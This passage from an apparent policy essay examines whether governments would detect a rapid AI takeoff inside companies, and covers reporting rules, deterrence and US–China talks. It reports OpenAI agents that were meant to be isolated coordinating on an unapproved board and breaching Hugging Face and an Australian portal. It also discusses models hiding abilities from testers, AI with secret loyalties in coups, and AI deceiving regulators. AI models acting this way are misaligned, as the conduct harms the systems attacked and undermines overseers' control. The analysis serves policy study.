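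For everything else, officials depend on what companies tell them. As of December 2026, the rules differ in who receives the information and whether they cover models that a company uses only in-house.

| Arrangement | Who receives the information | Status | Does it reach models used only in-house? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | Federal government | Revoked in January 2025 | Yes, from training onwards |
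| California's frontier AI law | State emergency office | In force | Partly |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | In force | Mostly not |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Federal government | Voluntary | Only models nearing release |
| White House accord | The company's own board | Voluntary | Yes, but the government receives no reports |

President Biden's 2023 executive order came closest to what a government would need to notice a takeoff. It used the Defense Production Act to make companies report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, along with its safety test results and the measures protecting its weights. Companies also had to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H200s. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the training threshold in less than 12 days.

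Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report to the government when they trained very powerful AI models, so a company could not avoid reporting by keeping a model unreleased. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports in 2024 but never finished the rule. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Seventeen months later he created a voluntary review of models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

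California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier AI. California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Companies normally publish a system card when they release a model, which is too late for officials who want to know what the model did inside the company before release.

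California's law goes further by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from in-house use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model that made research five times as fast might not count as such a risk, even though it could decide which company or country wins.

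The summaries also go to California rather than the federal government. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise requires companies to report to the state.

Under the EU's AI Act, a company has two weeks to notify the European Commission once it knows that a model will pass 10^25 operations in training, a tenth of the old American threshold. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But the act applies to models on the European market and largely exempts research before release. If an American company used a model only to build its successor, European officials might have no power over it.

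### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, covers in-house models. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies' promise to monitor their models' abilities and alignment "during training and deployment". The companies also promised to make sure their models do not hack other systems.

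*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) and other news reports describe the accord's four layers. Each company runs its own controls, has an internal team check them, brings in an independent auditor or evaluator, and has an independent board committee oversee the rest. The committee receives the reports and must make sure any problems are fixed.

None of the four layers includes the government. The accord creates no common auditor appointed by officials and no standard way of testing models, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. If an auditor found that an unreleased model was doing most of a company's research, the board would learn this, but the president might not. These steps are promises for now, though the signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn them into law as the technology develops.

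The Super Intelligence Force, led by the country's top intelligence official, may not fill this gap. Its announced task is to coordinate federal work, and a presidential announcement cannot by itself make a company open its records. Biden needed the Defense Production Act for that. An intelligence chief is also an awkward choice to monitor American companies, because US agencies are supposed to collect intelligence on foreigners.

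### Amodei's call for mandatory testing

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) had already recommended that developers quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that arises from AI-accelerated research. This duty fits the problem better because it would inform the government of the country that holds the lead and would not depend on a release.

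On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress for much more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed five principles for a law, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes the details:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or started using one in-house, and would disclose serious incidents.
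- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block releases, and also in-house training and use.
- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that its employees have.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without human involvement.
- The law would moderate how fast AI advances across the industry.

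A law like this would apply to in-house models more directly than any existing rule. But Amodei wrote that companies should share sensitive information with "independent evaluators and/or regulators", and if Congress required companies to share it only with evaluators, the government might know no more than it does under the accord.

The speed limit could help with detection as well as safety. Anthropic already bars any newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except for safety research. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Officials could use that time to test the model before it changed the pace of research.

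Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, criticized the plan because Amodei had not explained who would control the officials with the power to stop AI development. He also thought the rules would protect the established laboratories that had helped to write them. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the Democratic congressman Greg Casar argued that slowing down was not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control.

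Democrats, who have promised to make AI a priority, take over both houses of Congress in January 2027. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects Trump to veto any regulation they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may cooperate. In June, Amodei (2026) worried in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to go from an amusing toy to what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

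### How long OpenAI took to notice its own agents

Even a strict duty to report would not help if the company didn't know what its models were doing. OpenAI gave two examples of this in 2026.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

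The warning took much longer in the second case. OpenAI learned in August that an Australian government portal had been breached in June, and told the government on 10 September. That was 72 to 101 days after the breach, depending on when in June it happened, and at least ten days after OpenAI found out.

California gives developers 15 days to report the most serious incidents, counted from when they discover one, so the deadline would not have shortened the weeks before anyone at OpenAI knew. It might not have applied at all, because the law defines these incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers.

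Leading American companies are usually about two months apart, and their lead over Chinese companies is roughly six to eight months. Amodei's estimates are similar, according to Freedom Bunker: usually a few months at most between American laboratories, and no more than six to 12 months over China. A delay like the Australian one is therefore longer than the typical lead among American companies and up to half of their lead over China.

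The delay matters more if the leader speeds up. Suppose company A is two months ahead of company B when A's unreleased model starts to accelerate its research, and B continues at its old pace. The table shows A's lead when the government finds out, measured by how long B would need at its old pace to reach the level A has at that point.

| Time before the government finds out | A works at 2 times B's pace | 5 times | 10 times |
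|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 2.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.7 months |
| 72 days | 4.4 months | 11 months | 23 months |
| 101 days | 5.3 months | 15 months | 32 months |

METR estimates that Anthropic is moving at about twice its earlier pace, which is closest to the first column. At that speed, a government that took ten weeks to find out would still have time to act. At ten times B's pace, the company would be almost two years ahead by the time the government found out, and that company alone would hold the country's lead.

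Amodei's proposed waiting period would help only if it lasted longer than the delay before the government found out. Anthropic's 14 days would have covered the nine days OpenAI needed in July, but a 60-day wait would have ended before the Australian government heard anything. A 90-day wait might have been long enough.

Two breaches at one company cannot show how quickly a government would learn of a takeoff. They make the delay look too long in one respect, because it was nobody's job at OpenAI to supervise a break-in, whereas managers measure the speed of research and discuss it constantly. They also make it look too short, because Hugging Face had a reason to investigate and complain, but a fivefold rise in researchers' productivity would have no victim to report it.

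### Companies that announce their own acceleration

The best reason to expect a government to notice a rapid takeoff is that companies are already publicly reporting signs of acceleration. Anthropic publishes the share of its research that Claude leads, and it has let METR examine its internal data. Freedom Bunker quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick, who said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Officials in late 2026 could read about the acceleration in a newspaper, whereas in the takeoff that Bostrom feared, they might have had only days to spot a hidden project.

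Officials also have informants. The June order, for example, followed a discovery by Amazon's researchers. Rivals and suppliers have good reasons to report a company that is pulling ahead, and worried employees can warn officials or the press. But Amazon could test Fable 5 because Anthropic had released it, and nobody outside Anthropic could have run the same tests on a model kept in-house.

Company disclosures are also uneven, and METR has studied only Anthropic. Anthropic had new investors to impress that autumn, and Google wants customers to think it is ahead, so both have reasons to talk up their progress.

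Officials may also fail to act on a clear warning. Bostrom thought authorities might miss an intelligence explosion if politically motivated firms and academics fought the idea that their research was dangerous. In 2026 it was President Trump who dismissed fears that AI could escape human control. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and Trump and the companies signed their voluntary accord 75 days later.

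A company about to pull far ahead would have the most to lose by publishing its figures, because rivals could learn from them and the government might step in, so it could simply stop. But officials would learn more from a regular publisher stopping than from a company that had never published. In the earlier example with invented numbers, if the company would stop publishing for some other reason only one time in ten, officials should raise their 5% estimate to about 32%. That would be a good reason to ask the company what had changed, but it could decline to answer unless a new law or an order under the Defense Production Act required it to.

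## What changes strategically when the leader is a country and not a company

A government that notices its country's lead in time can make its companies wait for one another, defend them with an army and negotiate on their behalf. These powers matter most for how long the leader can be careful without losing its lead, and for what it could offer a rival in return for restraint. They matter less for whether a foreign government feels threatened, since a leading company would alarm it too. But a state is harder to stop from abusing its power than a company is, and a country full of competing companies would struggle to keep know-how from spreading.

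### Two months of caution or eight

In the running example, company A leads B, its rival at home, by two months and C, its rival abroad, by eight. Suppose A finds signs that its newest model hides abilities from testers. A could stop building a stronger model while it investigated, but B would catch up after two months. If B then carried on, A's pause would only have changed which company took the risk. If a rule made both A and B stop, C would need eight months to catch up with A. The rule would also have to cover any other domestic company ahead of C.

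Aschenbrenner argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that every month of a national lead matters for safety. He thought the greatest risks would come from a tight race through the intelligence explosion, with each side dropping its precautions for fear of the other.

Now suppose A's AI systems do research at ten times the normal speed, and A sets them to work on safety during the pause. Two months would then hold 20 months of ordinary research, and eight months would hold 80, or nearly seven years. These figures assume that B and C still need two and eight months to catch up, which means that their own research and their copying of A go no faster than before. If they speed up too, the pause shrinks:

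safety research gained = lead × leader's speed ÷ rivals' speed

| Speed of B and C | A pauses alone | A and B pause under one rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 months, worth 20 | 8 months, worth 80 |
| 2 times normal | 1 month, worth 10 | 4 months, worth 40 |
| 5 times normal | 12 days, worth 4 months | 48 days, worth 16 months |
| 10 times normal | 6 days, worth 2 months | 24 days, worth 8 months |

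The last row reflects the mistake Kokotajlo found in his 2019 essay, since a lead in ideas lasts a tenth as long if everyone works ten times as fast. The first row is close to his later view that people without advanced AI copy at human speed.

In every row, the country's lead is four times as long as the company's. The ratio grows if B speeds up and C doesn't. For example, B might hire A's researchers and soon work at ten times the normal speed too. A would then lead B by six days, but both would lead C by eight months, which is 40 times as long. So if know-how moves quickly at home and slowly abroad, a company has very little time to be careful on its own, and a rule that binds all the country's companies can achieve a great deal.

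The eight months are an upper limit. A country that wanted to stay three months ahead of C could pause for only five. Safety research might also speed up less than other research, because people have to check the results and decide whether to trust them.

Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model works on its successor. If one American company waited 90 days and made no other progress, a rival two months behind would end up a month ahead. If a law made every American company wait that long, China's current lag of six to eight months would shrink to three to five. The loss would be smaller if researchers kept working with older models, but each new generation would require another wait.

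A common rule adds much less under firm-level locality. If A were eight months ahead of B and ten months ahead of C, A could pause for eight months on its own, and binding B as well would extend the pause by only two months.

### Who could stop the leader

A company answers to courts, regulators and investors, and its customers can leave for a rival. It has no army or police. A democratic government answers to voters, courts and a legislature, but it commands the people who enforce their decisions.

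The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that courts can still restrain the government over AI, but also that some judges are reluctant to manage military AI during a war. They would probably be even more reluctant if the government ran the leading AI project itself.

Soldiers and officials are the last check on a leader who ignores the courts. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners trying to seize power ordered special forces to storm the Russian parliament building. The troops refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report, that advanced AI could remove this check even in established democracies by replacing the people who might refuse. They worried about AI workers that obey one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to AI that is very good at tasks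 such as hacking and planning. The table applies these dangers to a leading country and a leading company.

| Danger | Chief executive of a company | Head of a state |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers that obey one leader | Could replace employees who might protest or warn officials | Could replace soldiers, police and officials who might refuse orders |
| Secret loyalties | Could plant them in models that the army buys | Would need help from the engineers who train the models |
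| Exclusive access | Has it from the end of training until release | Could get it by contract, or by taking over a project |

A head of state attempting a coup already controls armed force and needs only to stop others from refusing to cooperate. A chief executive would first have to gain control of armed force, and the best way to do that is through the state, by supplying the AI that the army comes to depend on.

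An army that buys AI from several independent companies is harder to capture this way, because each company's models could check the others'. A government has that option only while several companies are close to the frontier, and loses it if one company pulls far ahead or if the government merges them into a national project. Domestically, the safest arrangement against this risk may be several companies with similarly capable models and a government that regulates them without owning them.

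From abroad, a state looks even worse as the leader than a company does. The European Commission can fine an American company under the AI Act, but not the American government. Foreigners can't vote in American elections either, so if Washington took over the leading company, a French customer would have even less influence than before.

The comparison could change if one company got far enough ahead. A firm whose AI was a year ahead of all others, including the AI its own government used, might deceive its regulators or make them depend on it. That possibility supports Aschenbrenner's preference for trusting the government over a chief executive.

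### Sabotage as a deterrent

Rival governments have more forceful options than lawsuits. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It is modeled on mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival about to gain dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project, and since every state expects this, none would try to gain dominance that way.

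The sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference in a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally to missile strikes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought the great powers were already in this position. They wanted governments to make it more stable, for example by building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

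How well sabotage works depends on how far apart the companies are. Suppose A is two months ahead of B and eight months ahead of C. If C's government knocked A out completely, B would still be six months ahead of C, so the lead of A and B's country would shrink only from eight months to six. To bring C level, the attacker would also have to cripple B and every other company in that country ahead of C, which would look much more like a war. If A were instead eight months ahead of B and ten ahead of C, knocking out A alone would leave C only two months behind B.

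A national project would make the country more vulnerable. Pooling most of its AI chips on one site, as Berg and Ho imagined, might lengthen the lead by a few months, but it would also give an attacker a single target.

There are several objections to MAIM:

- **Detection.** A missile launch is visible, but a takeoff inside a company may not be. Foreign spies would face the same difficulty as the company's own government, and they might notice too late or attack after a false alarm.
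- **Recovery.** Someone can copy a model's weights to another site. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued.
- **Credibility.** China might doubt that the benefits of bombing a data centre in Texas would outweigh the American response. If American officials expected China to back down, the threat would deter nobody.
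- **The line to cross.** AI progresses through many training runs, and no single one obviously counts as a bid for dominance.

Supporters could answer that even a modest risk of sabotage might persuade a government to reassure its rivals before a large training run. But the objections about detection and recovery get stronger as research speeds up. At ten times the normal speed, the leader would make two and a half years of ordinary progress while a rival spent three months preparing an attack.

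### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in their 2025 paper *The Manhattan Trap* that a national race to superintelligence is self-defeating. A government that starts one presumably believes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that other governments understand this. If they do, they have a strong reason to stop the leader, perhaps by war. An AI that could defeat every army would also be very dangerous if people lost control of it, and they would be more likely to lose control if they hurried. A government that kept control could turn the AI against democracy at home.

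Katzke and Futerman therefore think that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back than race if it can trust the other to hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. The table gives invented scores for the United States, where higher is better.

| Outcome | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
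|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| Only the United States races | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| Only China races | 1 | 1 |

Suppose American officials think there is a 60% chance that China will hold back. In the trust dilemma, their expected score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8 if they hold back and 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6 if they race, so they should hold back. At 50% the two choices score the same, and below that they should race. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing scores one point more at every probability. On Katzke and Futerman's account, making restraint easier to verify could therefore change what a rational government does.

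A company is more likely than a government to be in something like a prisoner's dilemma, because its owners would collect much of the profit from winning but suffer only a small part of the harm from a war. That is a reason to prefer that governments decide whether to race, although an openly national project would frighten rivals more. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang opposed an American Manhattan Project for AI partly because its supporters seemed to assume that rivals would accept a permanent disadvantage rather than try to prevent it.

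China may not distinguish much between an American company's lead and an American government's. The American government already has an intelligence chief coordinating its AI policy and restricts chip exports to keep the country ahead. A Chinese general worried about a model in a private data centre would have to assume the American army could use it.

The argument depends on what leaders believe. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Trump called the technology "almost completely good" in November, though he added that "we have to watch it". A president who thinks the danger is small may prefer winning to mutual restraint, which turns the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. Some people close to the technology are more worried. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that month that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control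 of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people. A government might also expect to win too quickly for its rivals to respond.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

The country that leads in AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage without using military force. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether it could do so by growing until it produces almost all of the world's output.

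The essay's main argument is about growth that speeds up. Large economies have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, so if American output is eight times Britain's and both grow at the same rate, it stays eight times as large. Once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, a country can use its output to make more workers, who produce more output. Its growth rate then rises with its size. Forethought illustrates this with the equation:

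Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Suppose a bloc's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. One bloc starts with 60% of world output and grows at 3% a year at first, and the rest of the world starts with 40% and grows at 2%. After 30 years the larger bloc has grown tenfold and the smaller one 2.5-fold, so the larger has 86% of the total. Three years later it has 98%. Four months after that, its output would become infinite under this assumption, so real growth would have to level off before then. Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much, as the essay acknowledges.

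The United States produces about 25% of world output. Because trading partners grow together, the countries producing the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it, so a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks an American lead in AI might raise the American share above half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The American share can't rise eightfold from 25%, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would have about 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

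No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would hurt any country's economy. If the United States had to rediscover what ASML knows, its chip production would suffer badly. But if every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, the American share of world output would not change, and an economy doubling every year would soon recover. The United States might also cut off trade gradually, or use the threat of doing so to get better terms of trade.

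Forethought found the spread of technology a much stronger objection. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a great deal by telling foreign workers how to build better machines. If several companies competed for this business, German factory owners, for example, might keep most of the profit. The new robots would also be in Germany and would build the next generation there. To prevent this, Washington would have to block many profitable sales, which would take a large, coordinated effort and conflict with American values. In Forethought's view, a US-led bloc might make that effort against authoritarian countries, or a small group might make it after a coup.

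Kokotajlo disagreed in the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He expects diffusion to be too slow to matter because he thinks copying happens at human speed unless the copiers have comparable AI. He argued that even a small country such as Israel could outgrow the world if it had a large enough head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it. He then acknowledged that the United States has more than ten times Israel's compute and would probably catch up quickly, so he had to assume that the United States would still need another six months.

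He compared the German robots to the factories and railways that European colonisers built in Africa, America and India, which did not make those places rich just by being there. The essay's author replied that the German government could tax the robots' output, and that ASML could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and deal with the second-best AI company instead. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligence could get around ASML by buying it, poaching its staff or paying its suppliers to switch customers. The author expected even that to take many months.

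Much of this disagreement is about how fast factories and robots could multiply, and the answer affects a company more than a country. Suppose a company has the only frontier AI and buys $1 trillion worth of machines and buildings, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If a rival will catch up in nine months, the company's capital must double about every month to overtake the rest of the world by then, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought expected capital to double about once a year soon after AI could match people at almost everything, and at that speed the company would need almost nine years.

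A country that started with a quarter of the world's capital and doubled it every year would match everyone else's combined in about 19 months, if theirs stayed the same. This gives it a large advantage over a company. The author later came to find the company's route more plausible, because its AI might be much better by the time it began building, but still thought it would probably fail.

A company can refuse sales that would help a rival more easily than a country can. A country adds this advantage to its own only if the state controls a single AI company or the government blocks sales by all the country's AI companies.

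A bloc of allies could also split from within. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this might refuse to begin. Forethought thinks one country is safer from such a split because its government could prevent it. A reader asked what would give the government that power if a few AI owners had most of the wealth and no longer needed everyone else's work.

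Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace doubted that a larger economy would let a country dominate others. He pointed out that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet both countries can resist American pressure because they could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The author conceded that the essay should have addressed this, but thought that a country so far ahead would eventually have the technology to disable its rivals' weapons. Until then, nuclear deterrence protects Russia and China from both an American company and the American government.

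The essay's other argument is that a leader could seize resources nobody owns yet, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest could have about a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives. A country with 60% of world output might not be able to take more than 60% of this, since its rivals would see the danger and claim their own share. But even a proportional division would make a temporary lead permanent. If a country had 90% of world output when it divided up the solar system, its rivals could later copy all its technology and still have only a tenth of the energy.

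The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, though a country with 90% of world output might not feel bound by it.

### What a state can offer a rival

If A promises to slow down, C's government has to trust one company that B could overtake within two months. If A's government promises that A and B will both slow down, and C's government promises the same for C, everyone can pause without using up any of the eight-month lead. A's government can also trade things that A doesn't control, such as chip licences and tariffs.

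The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in September 2026 they added AI to their trade talks. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026), from Chinese state media, reports that the eighth round of trade talks, held in the United States, was the first to include AI. At those meetings in Manhattan, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

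After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments confirmed that they would set up the AI safety channel, and the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would next meet by November. However, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had specified which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups might help keep disputes from escalating.

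On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If they later agreed to slow down, this exchange would be more useful than a hotline, since each side would need to know how the other judges whether a model is dangerous.

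Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. According to the Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz, China's foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. The report adds that nobody has defined human involvement, so a commander might have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed on a narrower rule that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

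These agreements could reduce the chance of an accidental war, which a company could not do by itself. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure might come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He said China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. A rule that slows decisions would work against that goal, and the army probably won't accept one that is unwritten and that nobody checks.

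Neither country has agreed to slow its AI development. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued its rule on renting chips abroad, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said that progress was easier on farm trade than on AI and chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

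A state's bargaining advantage also depends on how well it controls its companies. The US government can't promise that A and B will pause unless it has the legal power to make them, and the White House accord doesn't give it that power. A formal treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate to vote for it, and a later president might withdraw from it. A company can adopt or reverse a policy in an afternoon.

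So far the Trump administration has treated the lead as something to protect rather than trade. In the same interview, Bessent said the human-control agreement had "nothing to do with competition" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He called the American laboratories' technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If the United States paused, it would lose some of that lead unless China paused too, and the two governments have not yet agreed on any way to check whether the other has paused.
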